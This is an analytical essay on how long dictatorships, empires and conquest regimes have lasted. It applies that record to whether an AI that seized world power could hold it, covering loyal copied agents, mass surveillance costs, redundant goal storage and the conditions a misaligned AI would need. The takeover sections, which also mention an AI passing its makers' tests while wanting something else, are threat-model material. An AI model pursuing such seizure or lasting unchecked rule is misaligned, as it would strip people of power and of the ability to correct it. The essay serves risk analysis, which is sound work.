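If succession is the problem, a ruler who did not age might avoid it. Caplan thinks Stalin and Mao would probably still be in power if medicine had kept them in peak condition, and he put the chance for Stalin at 80%, according to a podcast page from 80,000 Hours. The Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg disagrees. He fitted a Cox proportional hazards model, which estimates how much a factor such as a ruler's age multiplies the risk of losing power at each point in a reign. In his simulations with this model, leaders who did not age stayed in power for only four more years on average. *AGI and Lock-in* cites this result.

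Sandberg explained the finding in an interview quoted in the forum discussion *Against immortality?*. A new dictator has many enemies and a high risk of falling. The risk drops as he gets rid of his competitors, then slowly rises, partly because he is ageing. Most dictators fall to the people around them long before old age becomes their main problem, as one would also expect from Svolik's count. Sandberg gives the average reign as 12 years or more, well above the seven years in the table, so he was probably counting a different set of rulers. The proportional increase, up to a third, may therefore be a better guide than the figure of four years.

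Caplan and Sandberg could both be right, because they mostly address different questions. Sandberg models how long one person holds office, while Caplan asks how long a totalitarian programme lasts. Khrushchev ended part of Stalin's programme when he closed most of the camps, and his own tenure ended when his colleagues removed him in 1964, but the regime continued after both. Ending ageing might do little for the typical dictator, whose own generals are likely to depose him anyway, but it might greatly prolong the programme of the rare dictator who has already made himself safe from them.

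An average can hide those rare cases. If only one ruler in ten stayed in power long enough for ageing to matter, an average gain of four years across all rulers would mean 40 extra years for each of them. And if one in fifty became impossible to remove, that could easily fail to show up in a data set of a few hundred rulers, nearly all of whom aged.

The disagreement about Stalin himself is real. For him to have had an 80% chance of still being in power today, had he not died in 1953, his risk of losing power would have had to average about 0.3% a year. Even monarchs had about a 5% chance of losing power each year, excluding natural deaths and foreign invasions. Stalin was unusually secure by the end because his allies could no longer threaten him. But Saddam Hussein and Gaddafi were in the same position, and both fell to forces outside their inner circles. The 80% estimate seems to give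 too little weight to wars and uprisings over seven decades.

### Digital surveillance and AI

Governments now have AI tools that Stalin lacked, which sharply reduce the cost and labour of watching a whole population. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes how surveillance can feed predictive policing, so that a state can act against people before they protest. If a dictator also needs fewer informers and police officers, there are fewer people who might refuse an order or join a plot, though he would depend more on whoever runs the surveillance system.

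Writing before modern AI, Caplan doubted that better surveillance would make totalitarian rule last longer. After Stalin, the Soviet Union kept its people in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year, so it did not fall for lack of information about the public. He thought the real danger to the regime came from secret sceptics inside the party. He worried more about brain scans or genetic tests that might expose them, and about drugs that might make a population docile.

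His argument is stronger for ideology than for tenure. Officers who plan a coup have to talk to one another, and a system that monitors their phones and movements might catch them. A future reformer can keep his doubts to himself for thirty years, do his job well, and wait for his colleagues to promote him, all without conspiring with anyone. Surveillance might therefore prevent many coups like those Svolik counted without stopping a reformer like Gorbachev from reaching power.

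*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the longer term. Autonomous AI agents could break the law or work against the regime, and the state cannot deter them with punishment or win their loyalty. If AI also takes over much of the work, many more citizens will be unemployed and resentful. This argument is theoretical. Historically, insiders have removed more than six times as many dictators as uprisings have, and a ruler who replaced his generals with AI systems would still depend on something that might turn on him, so the unreliable agents look like a bigger threat than the resentful citizens.

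Long-run data do not clearly show that digital tools have lengthened autocratic rule. Djuve and colleagues find that coups ended far fewer regimes in recent decades than in the 1960s and 1970s. Uprisings, which surveillance of the public should prevent, became more common in the decade before 2016. They ended regimes almost as often as in the peak periods around 1848 and in the 1920s. Most of that decade came before AI surveillance was widespread, and the phones that let a state track people also help protesters organise. Richer states can buy more surveillance, and high income by itself predicts regime survival, so the fact that heavily monitored regimes last longer would not show that monitoring was the reason.

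It is also too early to tell whether AI surveillance affects how long regimes last. Governments have used it on a large scale for little more than a decade, which is shorter than the median life of an autocratic regime. Halving the typical risk that a regime ends in a given year, from 5% to 2.5%, would raise its median life from 14 years to 28 and its chance of lasting a century from under 1% to about 8%. That would mean decades more repression for the people living under it. An even chance of lasting a thousand years would require cutting the 5% risk about seventyfold.

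## How long empires and conquest regimes last

An AI that seized the world would have more in common with a foreign conqueror ruling many peoples at once than with modern dictators, who have mostly ruled the countries they came from. Records of such conquerors go back about five thousand years and include a few regimes that lasted a millennium.

### Whether empires weaken with age

The usual figure for the average life of an empire, 220 years, comes from a short 2011 paper by Samuel Arbesman. Discover's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution* reprints the dates he used for 41 empires between 3000 BC and AD 600. Eighteen of them lasted a century or less, while Elam, in what is now Iran, lasted a thousand years. The lifespans, many short and a few very long, are close to an exponential distribution, which a constant yearly risk of collapse would produce.

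Statisticians call this kind of distribution "memoryless", because an empire's age does not help predict how much longer it will last. Human lifespans are not memoryless, because a ninety-year-old is much more likely to die this year than a thirty-year-old. Haywood, Khmaladze and Brownrigg, in *Here today, gone tomorrow*, found that the reigns of Chinese emperors from 221 BC to 1911 were memoryless too. However long an emperor had ruled, he had about an even chance of lasting another ten years.

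A larger sample supports Arbesman. *On the Life Cycle of Empires* (Ciliberti, 2025) covers 168 empires, which lasted a mean of 298 years and a median of 210. The standard deviation was 310 years, close to the mean, and the two are equal in an exponential distribution. A formal test found no significant departure from the exponential curve, though the test was lenient because Ciliberti had fitted the curve to the same data.

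Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues reached a different result in *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023). They applied survival analysis, a method from medicine that estimates the risk of death at each age among those still alive, to 324 premodern states. The risk that a state would end rose steeply for about two centuries after it formed, then levelled off. Luke Kemp, a member of the team, writes in the BBC's *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025) that the same pattern appeared in a second database of 291 states and remained when the team left out dynasties. Scheffer says in Resource's *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023) that the form of government made very little difference to a state's chances of survival. Among modern autocracies, by contrast, monarchies have far outlasted military regimes.

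Much of the disagreement probably comes from what each data set counts. Arbesman's table dates each empire from its "adulthood", so it omits the early years in which Scheffer and colleagues found the lowest risk. It gives Rome 400 years and Byzantium 350, while Ciliberti gives each of them more than a thousand. The team's main list, which Kemp (2024) compiled and describes in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, leaves out Elam and Venice, two of the five longest-lived empires in Ciliberti's sample, because their status as states or dates were too doubtful. It also counts Rome's change from republic to empire, and many changes of dynasty in China, as the end of one state and the start of another. Kemp says the dates reflect rough agreement among experts, who often don't define what they mean by the end of a state.

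Scheffer and colleagues had more cases and a second database to check them against, so their study is the better evidence about how long states last from their formation. A constant risk of ending is still a fair summary for empires that have already matured, and it agrees with their finding that the risk levels off after two centuries.

Whether a regime's risk of falling stays constant or rises with age matters most for very long rule. Suppose two kinds of regime both last about 220 years on average. The first kind faces a constant risk, and about 1 in 94 reach their thousandth year. The second kind's risk starts at zero, climbs steadily for two centuries, and then stays at 0.75% a year. Only about 1 in 850 of these last a thousand years, though they are much safer at first. Less than 5% fall in their first fifty years, compared with 20% of the first kind.

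Neither pattern suggests that empires keep getting safer once they survive their early years. If many had used their first century to secure the next two, the risk of collapse would have fallen with age, which none of these studies found. Even if no empire grew safer, the risk would also have fallen if the samples mixed fragile and durable empires, because the fragile ones would tend to collapse first. So the samples show little sign of a group of nearly permanent empires, though in Scheffer's data the rise in risk as empires age could be hiding one.

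Nobody has shown why states would become more fragile with age. Scheffer and colleagues suggest environmental damage, growing complexity, inequality and institutions that enrich a few at everyone else's expense as possible causes. Their co-author Tim Kohler argues in *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse, suggests analysis* (2023) that droughts and other catastrophes are often triggers that bring down a state only if it is already weak. Archaeologists have some evidence of such weakness from Neolithic Europe and from the Pueblo societies of the American south-west, where populations recovered more slowly from shocks shortly before a collapse. No such data exist for most premodern states.

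### Whether size protects an empire

An AI ruling the whole world would have the largest regime in history, so it matters whether large empires have outlasted small ones. *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities* (Taagepera, 1997) used historical maps covering five thousand years to measure how long empires and large states stayed above half of their stable maximum area. The median for the 78 that had run their full course was 130 years, and only 16 lasted 300 years or more. Durability did not seem to depend on size. *Cliopatria* (Bennett, Mutch and colleagues, 2025) found that most of nearly 700 states and empires, including the largest, also lasted a few centuries at most.

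Taagepera also found that the typical duration of empires had not changed in five thousand years. Over that time rulers acquired light cavalry, provincial bureaucracies, the compass and the telegraph, and the largest empires grew more than a hundredfold. Better tools for governing at a distance let rulers hold more land, but not for longer. One likely reason is that rivals and rebels got the same tools. An AI that kept its best technology to itself would have an advantage over rivals that few emperors had for long.

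Empires that grew slowly tended to last a little longer. Taagepera's rough formula is that an empire's duration in years equals 25 times the square root of the number of years it took to expand from 20% to 80% of its full size. The formula would predict 25 years of rule for a takeover that completed this stage in one year, but that forecast is unreliable because the correlation is weak and the figures for rapid conquests are the least reliable in the data. Still, the record gives no reason to think that a fast conquest would be especially durable.

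*Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* (Bennett 2022) offers one explanation of why larger states do not last longer. It simulates Europe, Asia and northern Africa from 1500 BC to AD 1500. Each state has farmers and a smaller class of warriors, and it annexes a neighbouring region if it can bring at least 20% more warriors there than the current owner can. Because armies weaken with distance from their base, expansion eventually stops, but the warrior class keeps growing. Once warriors in any region reach 85% of the number the land can support, the state splits into two factions that fight a civil war.

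In these simulations about 30% of states collapsed from within and neighbours annexed the rest. The larger a state was, the fewer rivals could invade it, and all of the very largest empires broke up from within. States that began with small populations and plenty of empty land lasted about 500 years before breaking up this way, while their successors, which started out more crowded, lasted about 200. Bennett built the 85% threshold into the model, so the results do not prove that a large empire must break up, but they show how an empire could become almost impossible to invade without lasting any longer. The model also reproduces fairly well where and when real states arose, although it does not allow nomads to conquer farming states, as the Mongols did.

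An empire at its greatest extent may be less secure than it looks. In Ciliberti's sample, empires that lasted less than three centuries typically grew to their full size and stayed at that size until they fell. Only the longer-lived empires shrank noticeably before falling, over about the last fifth of their lives. In *Apparent Strength Conceals Instability*, Lawson and Oak (2014) modelled factions that choose between accepting the political order and a costly rebellion. In their model, a little discontent is usually harmless, but it can trigger a sudden collapse once enough political inequality has built up. They argue that a state is least stable when its leaders are at the height of their power.

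### No empire has had the world to itself

The British Empire, the largest ever by area, covered about 35.5 million square kilometres at its peak around 1920, or 27% of the world's land outside Antarctica. The Mongol empire reached about 18%. China may hold the record by population, with 37% of the world's people in 1800. Every empire in these studies had territory beyond its borders from which enemies could invade and where rebels could find shelter, so none is direct evidence of how long a world regime would last.

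Taagepera found a long trend towards fewer and larger states. He measured it with an "effective number" of states, which gives large states more weight. It is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each state's share of the world's land, so four states with a quarter each would give an effective number of four. The number was near a million before the first kingdoms formed, fell to 9 when the British Empire was at its largest, and had risen to 24 by 1995. Extended forwards, the trend reaches a single state around the year 3800, or about 4300 if states are measured by population instead of land. Taagepera warns that extrapolation is not prediction. He adds that past empires often set size records by absorbing deserts and tundra, whereas any future record-holder would have to take land from other states. An AI that ruled the world this century would do so well over a thousand years earlier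 than the trend implies.

The studies offer only indirect, conflicting evidence about how an empire with no neighbours would fare. Ciliberti suggests that older empires are no safer than younger ones because their competitors are also adapting, so a lead rarely lasts. If so, a regime without competitors would escape the main reason the risk stays constant with age. But in Bennett's simulation, the largest empires had escaped most of the danger from neighbours, and internal conflict still destroyed them. World rule would probably remove one large source of risk, but how much longer the regime would last depends on how serious its internal risks are, which cannot be determined from the record of empires that had neighbours.

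A regime can also wrongly believe that no outside power could threaten it. In 1527 the Inca ruled about two million square kilometres and had no rival of comparable size in South America. They knew nothing of the Spanish conquest of the Aztecs a few years earlier, and within a decade the Spanish had destroyed their empire.

### What small groups of conquerors achieved

In *Cortes, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo treats such conquests as a warning to people who argue that an AI could take over only if it were more powerful than the rest of the world combined. He writes that Hernán Cortés arrived in Mexico in 1519 with about a thousandth as many soldiers as the Aztec capital had. Francisco Pizarro used similar methods in Peru. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand European soldiers, had by 1513 seized strategic ports around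 the Indian Ocean for Portugal. Kokotajlo thinks the conquerors had better technology than their opponents, but not overwhelmingly better. He thinks they also had an advantage in strategy and diplomacy because they, or people they had learned from, had experience with similar conquests.

Critics objected that European diseases largely explained the conquests. Kokotajlo published predictions, read a long nineteenth-century history of the conquests of Mexico and Peru, and reported the results in *Predictions/questions about conquistadors*. He learned that Cortés had controlled Mexico for several months before smallpox arrived, and that the epidemic killed many of his allies as well as his enemies. He still gave Cortés better than a 10% chance of winning without smallpox. In Peru, disease helped Pizarro mainly by reducing the number of Inca troops and setting off a civil war. The Inca then made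 the mistake of letting him through their defences and walking unarmed into his ambush. After more reading, Kokotajlo said in a talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, that his overall opinion had not changed.

In a more damaging reply, one reader drew on more recent histories to point out that the Spanish had overthrown two fairly new and very unpopular empires with the help of local allies, and that for a long time afterwards they had little direct control over most of the people there. They had much more trouble with the Maya, who were divided among many small states and had no single ruler whose capture would end the war. The Portuguese became one minor power among many in India. Kokotajlo accepted most of these facts but thought they were beside the point. He argued that people have been conquered once they have no realistic chance of expelling an invader, even if the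 worst consequences take another century to arrive.

The critic has the better case about reach, because Albuquerque's ports show that a small force can dominate a trade route, which is far less than governing the countries around it. But the Aztecs never got their empire back, which supports Kokotajlo's view of whether conquered peoples regain power. Comparing the Spanish with other conquerors who were greatly outnumbered by the people they ruled helps show how far that holds elsewhere.

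| Conquest | Length of rule | Local help | Absorption of the rulers | What outlasted them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish in Mexico | 300 years (1521–1821) | Tlaxcala and other enemies of the Aztecs, then local nobles | Limited; settlers formed a new elite | Language, religion, settlers' estates |
| Spanish in Peru | 291 years (1533–1824) | Rival Inca factions, then local chiefs | Limited; settlers formed a new elite | Language, religion, settlers' estates |
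| Mongol Yuan in China | 89 years (1279–1368) | Chinese defectors and officials, alongside Central Asians | Partial; the court withdrew to Mongolia | Provinces, Beijing as a capital |
| Manchu Qing in China | 268 years (1644–1912) | Ming generals and Chinese scholar-officials | Extensive | Most of China's present borders |
| Normans in England | 88 years (1066–1154) | English sheriffs and clerks | Almost complete | A new landowning class, a changed language |

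These five reigns average 207 years, close to the figure for empires in general, though five hand-picked cases cannot establish an average.

The Mongol and Manchu dynasties in China suggest that local officials can prolong a conqueror's rule while making the conquerors less distinct from the people they rule. The Mongols were wary of their Chinese subjects, gave many senior posts to foreigners and did not revive the civil service examinations until 1315. Rebellion broke out in 1351, and they lost China in 1368. The Manchus won over Ming commanders during the conquest itself, kept the examinations and appointed Chinese and Manchu officials side by side. They lasted three times as long, but by the nineteenth century most of them spoke Chinese. Two cases are too few to prove the point, and the Mongols also faced floods, plague and family feuds.

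In England, William the Conqueror kept the existing shires, courts and tax system but gave most of the land to his followers. By 1086 English landowners held only about a twentieth of the land. The Norman dynasty ended in 1154, and over the following centuries the descendants of the invaders came to think of themselves as English. In 1362 Parliament required the courts to hear cases in English because few people understood French. By then nobody could have restored the old English nobility, and few people would have known who its heirs were.

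### Modern occupations

More recent conquerors have faced nationalism, mass politics and foreign powers willing to arm a resistance. David Edelstein's *Occupational Hazards* (2004) examined about two dozen military occupations since 1815 and counted only seven clear successes, including West Germany and Japan after 1945. He judged success by whether the occupier secured its interests at an acceptable cost. Occupations usually need a long time to work, but the longer they last, the more the population resents them and the more the occupier's own public wants to leave. The successes were easier because people in the occupied country feared another power more than they feared the occupier. These occupations were meant to be temporary, so a failure does not necessarily mean the occupier was driven out while trying to stay.

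In *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), Peter Liberman studied industrial societies under foreign rule, including western Europe under the Nazis and eastern Europe under the Soviet Union, and found that a ruthless conqueror could extract a great deal from them. Modern economies produce a large surplus, and railways, telephones and central administrations help an occupier both tax people and control them. Most people kept working because open resistance was dangerous and nobody could be sure that others would join in.

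The two findings are consistent if restraint explains the difference. Many of the occupiers Edelstein studied wanted to leave behind a friendly government, so they needed some consent, while Liberman's most successful exploiters needed only obedience. An AI ruler that did not care what people thought of it would be closer to Liberman's cases. Even so, the Nazis held western Europe for only four or five years before outside armies removed them, and Soviet control of eastern Europe lasted little more than four decades.

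### The rulers fell, but the old order rarely came back

The record of these regimes is evidence against conquerors keeping power permanently. The Spanish, Mongol, Manchu and Norman regimes have all ended. Spain's hold on mainland Latin America grew for nearly three centuries, but its empire then shrank from 13.7 million square kilometres to 0.9 million between 1810 and 1830.

Conquered peoples did not usually get back what they had lost. Descendants of Spanish settlers led most of the independence movements in Latin America and governed most of the new states. A major indigenous uprising in Peru had failed in the early 1780s, and neither the Inca nor the Aztec state was ever restored. When Manchu rule ended in 1912, China became a republic and the Ming dynasty was not restored. The later People's Republic covers more than two and a half times the area of the Ming state in 1616, largely because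 it inherited land the Manchus had conquered.

China after the Mongols is the clearest exception. In 1368 a rebel leader drove out the Mongol court and founded the Ming, a Chinese dynasty that revived older institutions. The Chinese vastly outnumbered the Mongols and had continued to farm, serve in armies and staff local government throughout the occupation. In Mexico, disease and forced labour killed most of the indigenous population within a century of the conquest. When Spanish rule collapsed after three hundred years, no army, officials or royal court remained to restore the state that Cortés had overthrown.

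## The argument that an AI regime could avoid the usual causes of collapse

Every ruler in the historical record grew old, relied on other people, and faced neighbours or rebels who could use the same tools. An AI might have none of these weaknesses. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman make the most detailed case for this in *AGI and Lock-in*. They assume that the world has artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. They do not assume superintelligence. They then defend three claims:

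1. People could preserve detailed goals far into the future without losing any information.
2. With enough investment, people could build institutions out of AGI systems that would pursue those goals competently until something outside stopped them, or until the goals themselves required them to stop.
3. Such an institution could last for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions, provided that the great majority of economic and military powers agreed to create it and gave it the means to defend itself.

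All three are claims about what is technically feasible, with only a short discussion of whether anyone would want to do it.

### Keeping goals intact

Founders of past regimes could leave little behind except writing. The people who wrote the Bible recorded too little for anyone to work out what they would have thought about a dilemma created by modern technology. With AGI, founders could leave a mind that understood their intentions, and later generations could ask it new questions. An AI ruler would have an easier task because it would be preserving its own mind.

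Computer memory sometimes fails, so a single stored copy would not last. Digital error correction addresses this, in its simplest form, by keeping several copies, comparing them regularly, and overwriting any that disagree with the majority. The original is then lost only if most of the copies are corrupted in the same year, which is unlikely if each has, say, a 1% chance of corruption per year and they fail independently.

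| Number of copies | Chance of losing the original in a year | Chance over a million years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | Near certain |
| 3 | 1 in 3,400 | Near certain |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | Near certain |
| 9 | 1 in 82 million | About 1% |
| 15 | 1 in 1.7 trillion | 1 in 1.7 million |

Each extra pair of copies cuts the yearly risk by a factor of nearly 30. The risk falls exponentially because each pair adds one more simultaneous failure required for a loss, which multiplies the probability by another 1%. Modern error-correcting codes do the same job with much less storage. Computers can protect calculations in a similar way, by running each step on several machines and passing on the most common answer. The extra hardware grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so going from a billion steps to a billion billion only doubles it.

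This depends on the copies failing independently. If an event that would corrupt every copy had a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year, the goals would almost certainly not survive a million years, however many copies there were. Keeping copies on different continents protects against earthquakes and fires, but not against a mistake that the system itself sends to every site, like the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024. A careful AI could update its sites one at a time and check each before moving on.

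Only global catastrophes and deliberate attack could threaten an AI regime that kept copies of everything it needs around the world. *AGI and Lock-in* cites Ord's estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance this century of destroying humanity or permanently wrecking civilisation. At that rate, humanity would have a 37% chance of avoiding such a disaster for a million years. An AI civilisation should do better, since diseases would not infect it. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten people mainly by filling the sky with dust and killing crops, but an AI with nuclear power stations, and machines to maintain them, could keep running until the sky cleared.

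### Loyal agents in place of human supporters

Deliberate attack is the harder problem. Human rulers have faced it mostly from insiders, who carried out about two-thirds of the forced removals of dictators since 1946. In the lock-in argument, AI systems that share the regime's goals do every job its survival depends on, from commanding troops to generating electricity. No commander could then change sides, and a strike by human workers could not bring the regime down, so opponents would have to attack it.

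Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman use the term "dominant institution" for a body that has uncontested military and economic power, can produce any number of stably loyal AI agents, and tries to keep its power for as long as possible. They argue that nobody on Earth could overthrow such an institution. Its agents would make accidental mistakes, but these rarely add up to a revolution. A serious plot would take many steps, each of which the agents might notice, and the institution could fix every weakness it discovered.

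They concede that making AI systems reliably loyal may be very difficult, but they think a dominant institution would face an easier version of the problem than AI companies do. Agents of human ability could be enough for its purposes. It could also use slow and wasteful methods, such as spending years studying the inner workings of one system before using it, because it would have banned all rivals.

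In his Forethought essay, MacAskill asks readers to imagine that Stalin could have copied his own mind in the 1950s and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. He thinks such a regime could last indefinitely if no outsider interfered. But each copy might want to be the one in charge. *AGI and Lock-in* warns that copies of one person could end up fighting one another, because humans want things for themselves. An AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible could trust its copies to share that goal, but an AI that wanted a high score for itself could not trust its copies, because each would want the score for itself.

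### The cost of watching everyone

A dominant institution could in principle assign an AI of human ability to watch each person day and night. *AGI and Lock-in* estimated that the computing for one such AI cost about $10 an hour in 2022. That was the rent for eight Nvidia A100 chips, which together probably did at least as many calculations per second as a human brain. For eight billion people, this would have cost about $700 trillion a year, or seven times the output of the world economy. The essay's argument that the cost would be affordable therefore depends on computing becoming much cheaper and the world much richer.

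Renting the computing for one watcher costs about as much now as it did then. The H100, the chip that followed the A100, does about three times as much work. In mid-October 2026, customers were paying $2.74 an hour per chip, and the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Amazon charges $5.97, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026). One watcher would therefore cost between $7 and $16 an hour. Watching all 8.3 billion people would cost between $530 trillion and $1,160 trillion a year, roughly four to ten times world output.

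SemiAnalysis, in *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), reported that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose almost 40% between October 2025 and March 2026 because demand exceeded supply. An AI ruler would own its chips, so it would pay less than these rents, but it would still need electricity. About 22 billion H100s running at their full 700 watts each would draw roughly 15 terawatts, around four times the average output of all the world's power stations.

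Over a longer period, the price of computing has fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. If the cheapest of today's prices fell sixfold, a full-time watcher for everyone would still cost almost $90 trillion a year, about three-quarters of current world output. After a 300-fold fall, the cost would be less than $2 trillion, or about 1.5%. So an AI ruler could not afford this surveillance in its first years, but might afford it easily after a decade or two.

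An AI regime could start with a cheaper system, in which simple software screened everybody and passed 1% of people to a human-level watcher. The watchers would cost about $5 trillion a year at today's lowest price, or 4% of world output. There would be more watchers per person than in East Germany, where the secret police had roughly one full-time employee for every 180 citizens. Even so, surveillance protects a ruler only if loyal agents will act on what it finds. East Germany's leaders knew a great deal about their opponents in 1989, but their forces did not open fire on the crowds, and the regime fell.

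Other AI systems would be harder to watch than people. A watcher may not understand what a more capable system is doing, so *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that a dominant institution might have to stay at the forefront of AI technology or ban any AI better than its own. MacAskill points out in the Forethought essay that a regime able to design its subjects' preferences would not need to watch them. This may be realistic for new AI systems, but in the first years it would not help with the eight billion people who already have their own preferences.

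### Whether an AI escapes what brought down earlier states

*AGI and Lock-in* gives four examples of what destabilised states in the past: foreign intervention, ageing and death, new technology and social change, and internal rebellion. An AI ruler would escape some of these more fully than others.

Ageing is the clearest example of a cause of collapse that an AI regime could avoid. An AI does not grow old, and with copies in many places it could survive accidents and assassination attempts. This removes the succession problem that Caplan blamed for the softening of Soviet and Chinese communism. The problem returns if the AI replaces itself with better versions, because each successor might have different goals.

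An AI would escape the threat of foreign intervention only by ruling the whole world. An outside power can push a country to change without invading it. Japan almost completely gave up guns during its long isolation, then rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman need only show that a world government is feasible, and they argue that its absence so far is weak evidence against this because the technology to run one is recent. But feasibility alone would not protect an AI that had seized half the world. Its best hope might be what MacAskill calls defence-dominance, a state of technology in which holding territory is much easier than taking it. Castles and trenches each gave defenders that advantage until attackers found ways to overcome them.

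New technology has often changed which values and groups prosper. Farming favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. This source of change would end once a civilisation had invented everything important. *AGI and Lock-in* adds that a regime with an overwhelming lead would be safe even before then, because no single invention is likely to make a powerless group stronger than the regime. This argument is persuasive for a regime with a monopoly on research, but an AI that had only just taken power might not have one, just when inventions were arriving fastest.

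Internal rebellion can succeed in two ways. A regime's essential supporters can launch a coup or let one succeed, or rebels can be strong enough to win even if those supporters stay loyal. Loyal AI agents would prevent the first, and a large enough gap in power between the regime and the rebels would prevent the second. Whether an AI regime could avoid internal rebellion therefore depends almost entirely on whether its agents are loyal. Doing without human insiders would also have a small drawback, because coups sometimes keep a regime stable by stopping a leader from making reckless changes, and perfectly obedient agents would not stop the leader.

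### How confident Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are

They are confident that goals could be stored and that a dominant institution could defend itself. They are less sure that AI agents would be loyal and stay loyal. They know of no credible objection to this last claim, but they cannot rule out every way goals might drift.

They are most confident that a civilisation could remain stable for millions of years on Earth, because it could give up economic growth and new technology. It would then face few new situations and have little reason to change its values. They also think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years if no aliens interfere, and that the arguments justify a probability of at least 20%.

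Stagnation is the safest way for an AI regime to last, but it would not suit an AI that wanted as much of something as possible. Such an AI would have the most to gain from permanence, yet it would want to expand into space and keep improving its technology. Stagnation would suit an AI that wanted to preserve some state of affairs on Earth, although even that would end when the ageing Sun made the planet uninhabitable, in a billion years or more.

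*AGI and Lock-in* also names some outside threats that could defeat a stable institution. An alien civilisation might be stronger than ours, but we probably won't meet one for billions of years. After about 150 billion years, the expansion of space would leave only a few dozen nearby galaxies within reach, and a power that controlled them by then would never face outsiders again. There may also be physical threats we haven't discovered, since scientists have studied the universe for only a few centuries.

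Cybersecurity is the admitted weakness that could matter from the first day. In a world with one centre of power, a hack might cause worldwide damage that it could not cause in a divided world. Using identical agents makes this worse. A million copies of one system may share its goals, which is why a ruler could trust them, but they also share its flaws. An attack that works on one may therefore work on all of them, and adding more copies cannot prevent this. A ruler could protect itself by using agents of several different designs, but it would then have to establish the loyalty of each.

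### What an AI that seized power would still need

The third claim assumes that most of the world's powers agree to create the institution, whereas a takeover begins with an AI that most of them oppose. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect that a failure to align AI would probably end with misaligned systems ruling the world, but they leave that case out of their argument: "We won't discuss whether stable institutions would be possible in such a world." *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that many people who expect superintelligence assume that failed alignment means permanent disempowerment. The lock-in argument alone does not support that view, because a misaligned AI would still have to obtain several things that the argument assumes.

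- **Uncontested dominance.** An institution founded by agreement would start with the armies and industries of its founders. An AI would have to defeat, capture or win over whatever armies and industries remained in human hands.
- **An economy that runs without people.** Until robots can mine, build and repair everything the AI depends on, including chip factories and power stations, human workers could harm it by going home.
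- **Loyal agents.** The AI would be in power because its makers had failed to control what their systems wanted. It would need to solve that problem for its own agents, and its own history would show that a system can pass its makers' tests while wanting something else.
- **A monopoly on advanced AI.** Many people would still know how to build AI systems, and some of the existing ones might have different goals.
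- **Time.** Lasting stability might not be possible as soon as AGI exists. The AI would have to develop the necessary technology while holding off its enemies.
- **A reason to stay in power.** Some goals need only a short period of control.

An AI would find parts of this easier than a human government would. It might get loyal agents by copying itself, if its goals are the kind that copies share, whereas human founders would first have to get their goals into a machine. It would not have to negotiate a constitution with anyone, and it could use methods that its human subjects hated. An AI capable of taking over the world would probably be better at research than the human-level systems in the argument. But copying works only until the AI wants a more capable successor. It then faces the same alignment problem its makers did, with worse consequences if it fails, since the successor could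 overthrow it.

The lock-in argument is therefore a good reason to think that an AI regime could last a very long time if it survived its early years and met all these conditions. It includes no estimate of how likely a new regime is to do both.

### Competition and decay

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, once wrote on his blog Cold Takes that this century's dominant force, perhaps misaligned AI, would create civilisations that stayed highly stable for billions of years. He later named this as one of the two weakest points in his argument. *Weak point in “most important century”* reviews the reasons why past rulers could not keep things as they were. Karnofsky thinks technology could remove most of them, including ageing, the replacement of one generation by the next, natural disasters, and the difficulty of knowing what is going on in a large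 country. The exception is competition between societies, because advanced societies could still attack one another.

Karnofsky gives three ways competition might end. A few months' lead in AI could amount to several centuries' lead in technology, the major powers could agree to divide up space, or settlements in space might be easy to defend. If competition continues, he expects the most ambitious, productive and aggressive digital beings to fill the galaxy. No single ruler would last in that world, but ordinary humans would not regain power. He thinks this century could be humanity's last chance to shape the handover to something unlike itself, even if nothing is locked in afterwards.

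The economist Robin Hanson is more sceptical, and argues in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that immortality guarantees neither power nor fixed values. Biologists until recently thought individual bacteria were immortal, yet they compete fiercely. Firms, cities and nations have no natural lifespan, but their values change. This is a fair reply to arguments from immortality alone, but *AGI and Lock-in* also relies on error correction, loyal agents and dominance. Hanson's stronger point is that one power would first have to get far ahead of all the others. He thinks this would take a sudden, explosive jump in one AI's abilities, which he doubts will happen. MacAskill answers in the Forethought essay that once AI drives its own progress, growth would keep accelerating, so even a small lead could soon become decisive. They disagree mainly about whether anyone would gain dominance, which leaves open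 how long a dominant power would last.

Hanson makes a separate argument about duration in *Will World Government Rot?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He observes that large software systems decay as programmers add features and adapt them to new hardware. Parts that were once separate come to depend on one another, each change takes more work than the last, and eventually the owners discard the system and write a new one. Legal systems become tangled in a similar way, and empires rise and fall. He asks whether a world government would decay like these systems or resemble a whole biosphere, which keeps producing new things because its parts compete.

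This rot is a serious problem for an AI regime, which would be made of software. Error correction would not help, because it protects the stored original, while the rot comes from deliberate changes to the working version. The regime could avoid making changes, and so stagnate, or it could periodically rewrite itself from scratch and check that each new version had the same goals.

But a decaying institution does not always collapse. Hanson cites evidence that older firms grow more slowly than young ones but are no more likely to disappear in a given year. Decaying firms and empires often fall because a healthier rival replaces them, and a world regime would have no rivals. It might become slow and wasteful and still rule for a very long time, until it met a shock that a younger regime would have survived.

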